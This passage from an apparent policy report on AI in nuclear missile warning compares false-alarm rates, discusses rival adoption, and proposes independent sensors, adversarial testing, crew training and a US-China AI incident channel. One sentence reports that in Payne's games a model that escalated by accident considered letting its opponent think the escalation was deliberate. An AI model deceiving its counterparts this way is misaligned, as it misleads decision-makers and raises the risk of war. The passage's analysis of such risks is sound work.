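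Analysts in a crisis could do something similar with whatever language model they had. This is less likely with missile-warning software, which nobody could install on their own. A series of crises over several years would be more dangerous, because leaders would have time to demand new software but little patience for testing it.

We can use the worked example to show how much preparation matters by comparing how many false alarms get through over the whole decade if the country adopts AI now and if it waits five years.

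| Choice | False alarms that get through in ten years |
|---|---|
| Adopt now, with good checking | 0.04 |
| Wait five years and prepare, then adopt with good checking | 0.07 |
| Never adopt | 0.10 |
| Wait five years without preparing, then adopt with poor checking | 0.15 |
| Adopt now, with poor checking | 0.20 |

Waiting without preparing is better than adopting badly at once, but only because it postpones the harm, and it is worse than never adopting. The best choice is to adopt now with good checking, if the country can manage it, and cautious officials should not overlook that option. The main reason to prepare first is that it is hard to know in advance which of these outcomes a country will get.

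Plummer accepts that preparation is needed and wants Congress to fund it, starting with replacing old and disconnected computer systems that can't safely run advanced models. This preparation would shorten any later rush without committing the department to a particular product.

### What if a rival doesn't wait?

One country's restraint doesn't stop its rival from installing bad software. Suppose two countries each let through 0.1 false alarms a decade, for a total of 0.2. If one adopts AI with poor checking and its rate doubles, the total rises to 0.3. The careful country is then in more danger, and it can't remove the extra risk by changing its own warning system.

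Copying the rival would make things worse, though, because it would raise the total to 0.4. The careful country still controls its own share of the risk. The two shares also interact, since each side may notice when the other goes on alert, and a country with reliable warning is better able to recognise its rival's mistake. Even if the rival's AI threatened to find the country's nuclear forces, hiding them better would help more than rushing its own warning software.

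The best answer to this objection is to persuade the rival to be careful too, or at least to explain its accidents. That takes negotiation, which is one good use of a delay.

### How to use the delay

**Independent sensors** limit the damage from every other mistake. If a separate check caught nine in ten of the false alarms that got past the crew, the 0.2 in the example would fall to 0.02. This works only if the second check uses different data and software. Engineers can use the time before adoption to design new systems that keep satellite and radar readings separate.

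**Adversarial testing** means paying people to make the system fail. Plummer wants every AI system to pass an independent evaluation of this kind, including tests with deception, jamming and hacking, before it plays any part in an attack. Plummer also wants units to try systems in the field early, so that failures appear before the department decides what to buy. For warning software, testers could simulate faulty sensors and staged troop movements. For a language model, they should also reword the questions, add deadlines and repeat each prompt many times.

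Operator training matters more as false alarms become rarer. A crew that sees only two serious false alarms in a decade could practice on simulated ones, so long as the simulations run on separate equipment. In 1979, simulated attack data appeared on NORAD's live warning displays and caused a false alarm. Kreps suggests giving several units identical data and comparing their responses, which would show whether some crews accept alerts that others reject. Kreps also wants every AI recommendation to carry a record of the time, the model version, the threshold and the evidence. With such records, an agency could begin to measure how often people fail to catch mistakes, a rate for which the worked example used an invented figure.

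Finally, states can use the delay to negotiate confidence-building measures, which are steps that rivals take to make an unintended war less likely. These are usually less formal than arms control and commonly include sharing information, allowing observers, agreeing on rules for military operations and limiting readiness. Horowitz proposes an "autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies shared information to avoid misunderstandings. States would tell one another about the AI-enabled systems they deploy, so that they could more easily recognise an accident.

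Horowitz expects only modest benefits from an AI version of the naval agreement. The original mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict, and an AI version would work best in peacetime. Information that makes a rival's AI safer may also make it more effective. An attacker could also pass off a deliberate act as an accident. In Payne's games, when a model had escalated by accident, its reasoning sometimes included the option of letting the opponent believe the escalation was deliberate.

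After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced that the United States and China would start a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* reported at the time that neither government had explained what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or who would use it.

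Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly expected the channel to deal with cyber incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into foreign computers or an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that news of any incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. News of a false missile warning would have to reach them within minutes. A channel run by technical staff would probably be too slow, but it could help one side explain afterwards why its bombers had started their engines.
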